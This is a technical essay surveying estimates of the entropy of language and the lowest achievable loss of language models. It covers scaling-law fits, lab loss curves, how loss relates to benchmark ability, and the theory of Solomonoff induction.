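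Hilberg's formula also implies an entropy of 0.13 bits at 10,000 characters, but the models' losses are still around 0.7 bits or more. This doesn't strictly refute the formula, because these losses are only upper limits on the entropy, and a much better predictor might find patterns the models miss. But Scheibner and colleagues note that the decline they measured is far slower than the data from short contexts would suggest.

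A weaker version of the conjecture, in which the entropy falls to zero much more slowly, is harder to dismiss. One argument for it is that long texts keep reusing what they have already established, so a growing fraction of their characters is nearly certain. The argument against it is that writers keep making choices that the earlier text doesn't determine. De Giuli expects the limit to include choices such as which of two synonyms to use. If a text introduces new facts or arbitrary choices at a steady rate, however low, its entropy rate is above zero.

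Measurements up to 10,000 characters can't settle this. Consider two made-up curves, one of which levels off at 0.70 bits and the other of which goes to zero:

| Context in characters (N) | 0.70 + 6.3/N^0.6 | 1.07/N^0.043 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| 3,000 | 0.752 | 0.758 |
| 10,000 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 0 |

From 1,000 to 10,000 characters, the curves differ by less than 0.01 bits, which is less than the noise of about 0.02 bits in the curves that De Giuli traced. To tell the curves apart, you would need contexts as long as a book and a model that could make full use of them.

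### The Chinchilla law

The other kind of extrapolation is over the size of the model and the amount of training data. Its best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. With unlimited parameters and data, both terms go to zero and the loss falls to E, which Hoffmann and colleagues took to be the entropy of natural text.

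Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. For Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was their test of the law, the data term uses 1.4 trillion tokens:

- The model-size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083.
- The data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163.
- The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

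The gap is therefore about 0.25 nats per token, or 13% of the loss. Halving the model-size term requires 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term requires 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times the compute. The resulting model would have about 540 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, and its loss would still be 1.81. Halving the gap again would take another 90-fold increase in compute.

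In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered about 240 of the training runs from a graph in the original paper and refitted the same formula. The published values described the recovered runs poorly, and the published error ranges were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

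| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Original fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Compute needed to halve both terms | 91 times | 49 times |

Both fits use the same formula and runs from the same experiment, and their predicted losses differ by only 2%. Yet the estimated gap to the lowest possible loss shrinks by more than a third, and the compute needed to halve it falls by almost half. A small error in fitting the measured losses can therefore cause a large error in estimating how far a model is from the limit.

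### A formula with almost no floor

The Chinchilla formula assumes that extra data helps small and large models at the same rate. A newer formula, Farseer, lets that rate depend on model size. It also replaces the constant E with a term that can keep shrinking as the model grows.

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted both the Chinchilla and Farseer formulas to the results. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193 nats per token, while Farseer gave 0.0000008, which is effectively zero.

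The two fitted the original runs about equally well, with average errors of 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer. Luo and colleagues then trained three more models with much more compute to see which formula predicted their losses better:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
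| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.254 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.256 |

Farseer was closer all three times, and the Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss each time, as we would expect if its floor were too high. But this doesn't show that the true floor is zero. All three measured losses are above 0.25, and a formula can be accurate in that range and still be wrong about the loss with infinitely many parameters.

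For the best of the three models, the Chinchilla formula implies a gap of 0.034 nats, or 14% of the loss, while Farseer implies that the gap is nearly the whole loss. The formulas also make different predictions at model sizes that companies already train. With 22 billion parameters and unlimited data, Farseer predicts a loss of about 0.11, half the Chinchilla floor of 0.2193. No developer has unlimited code, but a single measured loss clearly below the Chinchilla floor on the same test text would rule out that floor.

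Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the lowest possible loss is near zero, but it applies only to a model that has memorised its training set. A passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a training set, so only one token follows it there, and the entropy of that next token is zero. The study measured losses on code outside the training set, so the argument gives no reason to expect those losses to approach zero.

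### Where the exponents come from

Both formulas are empirical fits. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead try to use two properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data.

One property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. They find that it falls roughly as n^−β, where n is the distance in tokens. A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if this correlation is larger than the random noise in its training data. With D training tokens, the noise is proportional to 1/√D. Setting the correlation equal to the noise shows that the longest useful context grows as D^(1/(2β)).

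The other property is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as more context becomes available. They find that the part above the limit falls roughly as n^−γ. Combining this with the length of the useful context gives

loss − floor ∝ D^(−γ/2β).

This holds only if the model, once it can use a given context at all, quickly learns to use it well. Cagnetta and colleagues expect deep networks to do this and shallow ones not to.

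For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured β = 0.94 and γ = 0.265, which predicts an exponent of 0.141. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, they measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which predicts 0.185. They then trained small models on different amounts of text from each set, and the losses fell at rates consistent with these predictions. They adjusted nothing to fit those rates, although measuring γ required trained models.

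If the WikiText exponent held indefinitely, ten times as much data would make the useful context 3.4 times as long, and halving the gap would take about 140 times as much data. For TinyStories, halving the gap would take about 40 times as much. These numbers apply when only the amount of data limits the model's performance.

The derivation gives the rate at which the loss falls towards its floor, but not the floor itself. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it only on contexts of up to a few tens of tokens. Over that range they could treat the entropy as falling towards zero, and a small positive floor would have been hard to notice. Their theory also explains how fitting a curve to the losses might give a misleading floor. Once the useful context is as long as the model's window, more data can't extend it, and the loss levels off. A model with a longer window could reach a lower loss.

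### Why a fitted constant is not the entropy of language

The floor of 0.593 bits per byte from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) applies only to predictors that see at most 512 bytes of context. The same paper fitted a second floor of about 0.46 for web pages from August 2026, with up to 1,024 tokens of context.

Here are the fitted floors beside the lowest losses the November paper reports for the same kinds of text. Bits per character and bits per byte are nearly equal for English.

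| Source of the floor | Text | Context | Fitted floor | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Giuli | C4 web pages | extrapolated without limit | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.60 |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | educational web pages | 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.638 |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* | web pages from August 2026 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.46 | 0.48 |

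The first row can't be right, because GLM-4.5-Base has already reached a loss of 0.60 on C4, well below all the fitted limits. Memorisation may explain some of that, since C4 dates from 2019 and newer models have probably seen parts of it. But the limits came from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a curve showing how those models improve with context can't account for what a larger model would learn. The November paper has a similar problem. One of its comparisons uses an earlier estimate of 0.63 for the C4 floor, although two of the models it tested score lower.

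Even a perfect fit gives the lowest possible loss only for the context length the models used. The 1.69 in the Chinchilla law comes from models with a fixed context window, so a longer window could lower it.

The estimated limit also depends on the mixture of text. The fitted limit is 1.20 bits per character for poetry and 0.69 for Wikipedia, so a company could lower its estimate by testing on more encyclopedia articles and less poetry. Code is even more predictable than Wikipedia. The ranking of models can also change with the text and the context. Kimi-K2-Base beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base in the 512-byte test, but DeepSeek has the lower loss on the August 2026 pages.

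Finally, the estimate depends on which models go into the fit. For the August 2026 pages, the November paper used 28 groups of models from five families, none with more than about 15 billion parameters. It let each family improve at its own rate but required all of them to share one floor. The best-fitting floor was 0.46, but anything from 0.38 to 0.51 fitted nearly as well. The floor can't be higher than a loss already achieved, so the researchers cut the range off at 0.48, the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

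DeepSeek's loss on these pages could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.11 bits per byte above the lowest possible loss. The paper calls uncertainty about that minimum its most important limitation, and the same uncertainty applies to any lab's loss curve when the minimum is unknown.

### Repetition in human and generated text

Another way to look for a gap is to compare model-written text with human-written text. A model with the lowest possible loss would assign the same probabilities as the source, so text sampled from it would have the same statistics as human text. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) tests this by counting how often sequences of characters repeat.

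The method counts repetitions in a text by subtracting the number of distinct blocks of m characters from the total number of such blocks. For example, ABACABAD contains seven blocks of two letters: AB, BA, AC, CA, AB, BA and AD. Five are distinct, so there are two repetitions. In the novel *The Hermit of Far End*, blocks of up to nearly 60 characters repeat, while in a shuffled copy only much shorter blocks do.

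Tanaka-Ishii used these counts to estimate how quickly the variety of possible blocks grows as the blocks get longer, and summarised the growth with an exponent. The study compared 100 long texts from each of four OpenAI models with 100 books of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books. The generated texts averaged about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 600,000 for GPT-5. The exponents for human books were stable on average, while those for the generated texts shifted significantly with model size.

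The counts are also relevant to Hilberg's conjecture. Growth as a power of the block length, which Hilberg proposed, fitted *The Hermit of Far End* less well than slower growth based on a power of the logarithm. But Tanaka-Ishii left the entropy rate out of both formulas because blocks this short don't allow a reliable estimate of it, so the better fit doesn't show whether the entropy rate is zero.

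The difference between the human and generated texts is evidence that the models don't imitate human writing perfectly, but it is weak evidence about their loss. Post-training had shifted the GPT models away from ordinary text, and nobody had trained them to write like the average author in Project Gutenberg. A better test of how closely next-token training approximates human writing would be to have base models continue passages from recent books and compare the results with the original text.

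Even that test could find clear differences in a model very close to the lowest possible loss, because small errors add up over a long text. A gap of 0.02 bits per character is only a few percent of the loss of today's best models, but over a book of 600,000 characters it comes to 12,000 bits, easily enough for a statistical test to tell the model's writing from a person's.

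## Reading the labs' loss curves, and what loss says about ability

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model. It had tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training.

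*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but in the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he says he doesn't know what they will be. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level.

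| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity | Bits per token | Bits per byte, at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 2.69 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning | 2.48 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| below 0.80 | major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics | below 2.23 | below 1.15 | below 0.29 |
| 0.76 | solutions to long-open mathematical problems | 2.14 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
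| 0.68 to 0.70 | abilities nobody has yet identified | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 0.25 |

The conversions assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most labs do. A loss of 0.76 is then a perplexity of e^0.76 = 2.14, or 0.76/0.693 = 1.10 bits per token. The last column also assumes that a token covers four bytes of code on average. The same loss would be 0.37 bits per byte if tokens averaged three bytes, and 0.22 if they averaged five. That range is wider than the entire improvement since GPT-3.5, so comparing OpenAI's figures with other results in bits per byte requires knowing the actual average token length.

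A perplexity of 2.14, or about 1.1 bits per token, means that the average token is about as hard to predict as a toss-up between two options. Individual tokens can be much easier or harder than that. If nine tokens in ten took 0.1 bits each and the tenth took 10 bits, the average would still be about 1.1 bits.

### The faster fall in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The fit, which excludes the unreleased model, shows log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news report (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till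 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months at the later rate, or about three years at the earlier one. The forecast therefore depends on why the fall sped up, and the later rate comes from only a few models released within nine months.

The earlier rate of decline was also uneven. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the year after GPT-3.5, with a loss 0.08 lower. At 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started falling again with GPT-5.3. The history looks more like two large drops with a plateau between them than a slow trend followed by a fast one.

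One explanation for the second drop is that several delayed improvements arrived together. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, the company had a new model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used the computing power that had built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large training run, since outside estimates are that such runs take three to four months.

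GPT-4.5 supports this explanation. It was an unusually large model from early 2025, and Don't Worry About the Vase says its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. So OpenAI could reach about that loss a year earlier by building a bigger model, but its mainline models didn't reach it until 2026. If the 2026 drop in loss comes mostly from clearing a backlog, it should slow once the backlog is gone.

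AI-assisted research could have the opposite effect, because better models could keep speeding up the search for better training methods. 杨 reports that Pachocki said AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. But he expects the possible "avalanche" of pretraining advances in 2027 at the earliest, so his account gives little reason to think AI caused most of a change that began in February 2026.

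The change could also come partly from how OpenAI measures loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. The graph also may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and each is harder to predict. If tokens in this code became 3% longer, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected switch would hide some progress in 2024. It couldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

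Ord's other objection is that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data. The models' perplexities on each of the three correlated strongly with their perplexities on the others. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of the open-weight models did.

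Anthropic's losses help to separate these explanations. The company published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect that if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. Anthropic's smaller acceleration, if real, needs another cause, such as more computing power or help from AI.

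### Whether the curve is approaching a floor

OpenAI's loss curve does not flatten in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as confirmation from inside a closed lab that pretraining is still improving, and the latest losses support his reading.

The curve looked flat for most of the previous three years. At the end of 2025, someone fitting a floor to the losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 might have put it near 0.9, but within a year OpenAI's loss had fallen to 0.76. Loss plotted against the date can level off because a company has stopped scaling up its training runs or because its research has stalled. Looking for a floor would require plotting loss against the computing power and data behind each model, which is how researchers fit scaling laws.

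A steep fall in loss doesn't mean the floor is far away either. The table gives three made-up floors for OpenAI's code, all consistent with the published losses.

| Assumed floor | Gap at GPT-4 (0.91) | Gap at 0.76 | Share of GPT-4's gap now closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 58% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 21% |

OpenAI has closed most of the gap that remained at GPT-4 if the first floor is correct, but only about a fifth of it if the last one is. A future model that reached 0.60 would rule out the first floor but not the other two.

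Even a good estimate of the floor for this code would be of little use for other text. The small code models that Luo and colleagues trained in 2025 had losses of about 0.26 nats per token on their own test code, a third of what OpenAI's best models achieve on OpenAI's code. The difference probably comes from the tokenizers and the code itself, since public code is full of near-copies and a company's private code contains names and conventions that appear nowhere else. It is not evidence that a model with six billion parameters is better at programming than GPT-6.2 Astra.

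More context should also help a lot with predicting a private codebase. A function's name may be hard to predict when a programmer first writes it but almost certain in every later file that uses it. If OpenAI changes how much context it gives its models, both the measured loss and the limit could therefore change.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Pachocki proposes that labs agree on losses they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan replies that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes the article's central evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

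OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, show how large the effect can be. Both have a loss of about 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief's account of Kaplan's figures, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o1 has 142.5. The o1 model is one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

The Rupture Brief describes these as scores on an internal Anthropic index. They are probably from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Kaplan's article compares loss with that index, and the research group Epoch AI gives o1 an ECI score of 142.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 are more than three-quarters of that 20-point gap.

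OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, scored 147.06 in April 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 that August. Both came out while the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of ability, and that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

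If o1 started from the same base model as GPT-4o, which would explain their matching losses, the two scores come from one pretrained network with different post-training. Pachocki can accept that result, because he thinks post-training draws out abilities that pretraining has already put there, and GPT-4's loss was low enough for chains of thought to work. His disagreement with Kaplan is then about how much each stage contributes. Giving the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses could help resolve it. If the model at 0.99 gained almost nothing and the model at 0.91 gained fifteen points, then a low loss would be a precondition for the later gains even though it doesn't measure them.

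According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. A plausible reason is that most tokens don't take several steps of reasoning to predict, and the ones that do, such as the result of a calculation, are too rare to affect the average loss much.

### Why the benchmarks didn't bend too

Loss fell faster in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. This is puzzling, because if a lower loss makes models more capable, ability should have grown faster too.

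On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, including those in a chain of thought. Better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly the same. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use in different proportions over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

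A made-up example shows how this could hide the break. Suppose that in 2025, better use of output tokens added 12 points to a capability index and lower loss added 2. In 2026, better use of tokens added 5 and lower loss added 9. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though lower loss added more than four times as much in 2026.

METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to score the same models with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should be fairly flat from 2023 to 2025 and then rise sharply in 2026.

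A little evidence of this kind already exists. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each task and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change.

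### How closely ability follows compression

Before reasoning models, loss was a very good guide to benchmark scores. In 2024, researchers tested about thirty open models on twelve benchmarks and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode fresh text. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. The same pattern appeared separately for knowledge, programming and mathematics.

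Meta's OPT models, an older family with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, suggest why loss alone could predict ability so well. When models of different sizes reached the same perplexity, their predictions were improving most on much the same tokens. If models learn things in roughly the same order, we can use a model's loss to tell how far along it is and guess what else it has learned.

A 2025 comparison of models built for programming found that ability rose along a curve, with the logarithm of compression. The researchers had first given every model the same brief training on how to format its answers, so that none would score badly just for getting the format wrong. They suggested that the straight line found earlier was one end of this curve. On such a curve, equal percentage reductions in loss bring equal gains. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 (10.5%) would therefore produce about a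 third more improvement than a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 (8%), although both are 0.08. If the same curve applied to OpenAI's code, it would give some support to Pachocki's expectation that small reductions will matter more as the loss gets lower.

Ivanov's November 2026 estimate brings in post-training. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The method has three steps:

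1. Measure the log-perplexity of each base model on text newer than its training data, adjusted for the tokenizer.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that log-perplexity and the release date.
3. Compare the yearly gain at a fixed perplexity with the yearly gain of the best open-weight models.

At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their recent progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in compression.

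The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. In the 2024 comparison, compression alone accounted for about the same share, since 0.95 squared is 0.90. The two comparisons used different models and benchmarks, but they suggest that estimating a model's score from its loss now also requires its release date.

The release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but later models may also have used more output tokens or trained more on material resembling the benchmarks. The formula adds the effects of perplexity and date, so it can't show whether better post-training helps a model with a low loss more than one with a high loss. Ivanov also found that restricting the data to one lab's models could change the estimate considerably, and thinks the result may not apply to closed models such as OpenAI's.

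### One token in a million

A correlation across many models says little about any particular ability, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose that a model learns a fact that matters on only one token in a million. Before learning it, the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2,048, which costs 11 bits. Afterwards it gives a probability of 1/2, which costs 1 bit. The saving on that token is 10 bits, and the change in average loss is

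10 bits / 1,000,000 tokens = 0.00001 bits per token.

The log-perplexity levels Pachocki names, such as 0.91 and 0.76, have two decimal places. A change of 0.01 is 0.0144 bits per token, which is what a model would save by learning about 1,440 such facts, if no two of them matter on the same token. A model could therefore learn hundreds of these facts without changing the rounded figure. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 equals the savings from about 21,600 of them.

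Measuring the effect of one fact would be hard even with more decimal places. Suppose two models' losses on the same token typically differ by half a bit in either direction, and these differences are independent. Over ten million tokens, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.00016 bits, sixteen times the effect of the fact. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take 2.5 billion tokens. A small held-out set might not even contain the relevant token.

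Learning something trivial can lower the loss much more. If a model learns a company's preferred spacing and saves 0.1 bits on every tenth token, its average loss falls by 0.01 bits, a thousand times the reduction from the rare fact. The spacing may be useless, while the fact could make a proof work or reveal a security flaw. How often something occurs in text is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters when someone uses the model.

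Small improvements can also matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model has a 98% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole proof without a mistake 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, but the loss at each step falls by only 0.015 bits. If those steps make up one token in a thousand of the test text, the average loss falls by 0.000015 bits.

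## Comparing a language model with the universal predictor

Solomonoff's universal predictor has to learn a source from the text itself, so comparing a language model with it involves both how much text each needs before it predicts well and how low its loss eventually gets.

### Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program written in one language will run in another if you put an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter's length is negligible beside a gigabyte of text, but for strings of a few dozen symbols it can be larger than the differences being measured. Different machines can still agree fairly well on short strings. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*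 (2026) compared complexity estimates from two unrelated families of machines on binary strings of up to 12 symbols and found a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. With a less symmetrical version of one machine, the correlation was about 0.8.

No program can compute K(x) for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know which of the shorter ones will run forever, and there is no general method for finding that out.

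Solomonoff's prior counts every program that could have produced a string, and not only the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) formally defines the universal predictor using a machine that reads its input in one direction only. If the input is coin flips, a particular 20-bit program appears with probability 2^−20, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The predicted probability that a symbol follows x is M(x followed by that symbol) divided by M(x).

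Suppose only three programs have outputs that begin with 0101. A 5-bit program and an 8-bit program continue with 0, and another 8-bit program continues with 1. Then M(0101) is 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/256, or 10/256. The programs that continue with 0 contribute 9/256, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.9. A real universal machine has infinitely many such programs, and some never print another symbol. The probabilities of 0 and 1 can therefore add up to less than one, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out.

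### The cost of not knowing the source

Let μ be any source whose probabilities a program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. The main guarantee takes four steps:

1. With a fixed amount of extra code, a program for μ can turn coin flips into text drawn from μ, much as an arithmetic decoder turns bits into text.
2. Coin flips fed to the universal machine begin with that program with probability 2^−K(μ), ignoring the extra code.
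3. When they do, the remaining flips make the output begin with x with probability μ(x).
4. Other programs can only add to the total, so M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x), up to a constant factor.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

bits needed with M ≤ bits needed with μ + K(μ) + a constant.

This holds for every string, not just on average. Using the universal predictor instead of the true probabilities makes the compressed string longer by at most the length of a description of the source, no matter how long the original string is.

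Imagine a source with a complexity of 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. The constant is too small to matter here.

| Tokens of text | Largest possible average excess over the entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.1 |
| 10¹³ | 0.001 |

Over ten trillion tokens, the universal predictor's loss per token is within a thousandth of a bit of the source's entropy rate. For a large enough body of text, the two are therefore practically equal. They differ earlier, while the predictor is still learning.

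Trained networks seem to learn much more slowly than the universal predictor. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, the bound is 0.007 bits per token, averaged over the whole run. Under the two fits of the Chinchilla law, the model's gap at the end of training is 0.36 or 0.23 bits per token, which is 30 to 50 times as much. But this comparison assumes a value for the complexity of the process that produces the internet's text, which nobody knows. If the complexity were 10¹² bits, the bound would be 0.7 bits per token, and Chinchilla's gap would already be below it.

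### Why no computable predictor has the guarantee

Sterkenburg (2026) presents universal prediction as an attempt to find one computable method that works on every computable pattern, and shows that the attempt fails. The proof generalises an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, one can build a sequence by always adding the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit on every symbol. Yet the sequence is deterministic, because a program containing a copy of the predictor and a short loop can print it.

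A language model is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is some sequence that it predicts badly. But the program that prints this sequence has to contain the model. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, so the universal predictor might also do badly until it had seen a trillion symbols. Putnam's argument therefore shows that no language model matches the universal predictor on every sequence, but it gives little reason to expect a large difference on any sequence that someone might want to predict.

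### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

The universal predictor also has unlimited time to compute, which matters much more in practice. Suppose a cryptographic generator with 10,000 bits of code expands a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The code and seed together form a program of about 10,128 bits that produces the output, so the universal predictor's total loss is at most about 10,128 bits, or roughly 0.01 bits per bit of output.

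A predictor running on a real computer would have to find the seed. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), and a machine testing a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. There is no known shortcut for a good generator, so a feasible predictor can do no better than give each bit a probability of 1/2.

| Quantity | Bits for the whole million-bit output |
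|---|---|
| Entropy, if someone picks the seed at random | 128 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | at most about 10,128 |
| Lowest loss of a feasible predictor | about 1,000,000 |

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If a pseudorandom generator is secure, the best predictor with a realistic limit on its running time needs almost n bits to encode an n-bit output. No one has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

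Web text contains some material of this kind, such as encryption keys and password hashes. In a milder and more common case, the earlier text determines what comes next, but working it out takes too long. If a page gives two large primes and then their product, a model could in principle multiply them and predict the product perfectly. If the product comes first, the model would have to factor it to predict the primes. The total entropy is the same in both orders, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for some functions the lowest feasible loss depends on the order.

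They also tested the effect of order on chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the reverse order. The reverse order was harder to predict and gave a higher loss, since a model has to work backwards from the position to the moves. But after some further training, the models trained on the reverse order were better at judging which side was ahead, and equally good at chess puzzles.

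The lowest loss a model could reach on existing hardware may therefore be well above the entropy rate. An extrapolated loss curve can at best estimate the limit for predictors of the same kind that use similar amounts of computation. A method that computed more before each prediction might reach a lower loss.

### Separating structure from randomness

Epiplexity is a measure that Finzi and colleagues propose for how much a predictor with limited computation can learn from data. Among all the probability models that run within a chosen time limit, take the one that minimises

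length of the model's program + average bits needed to encode the data with it.

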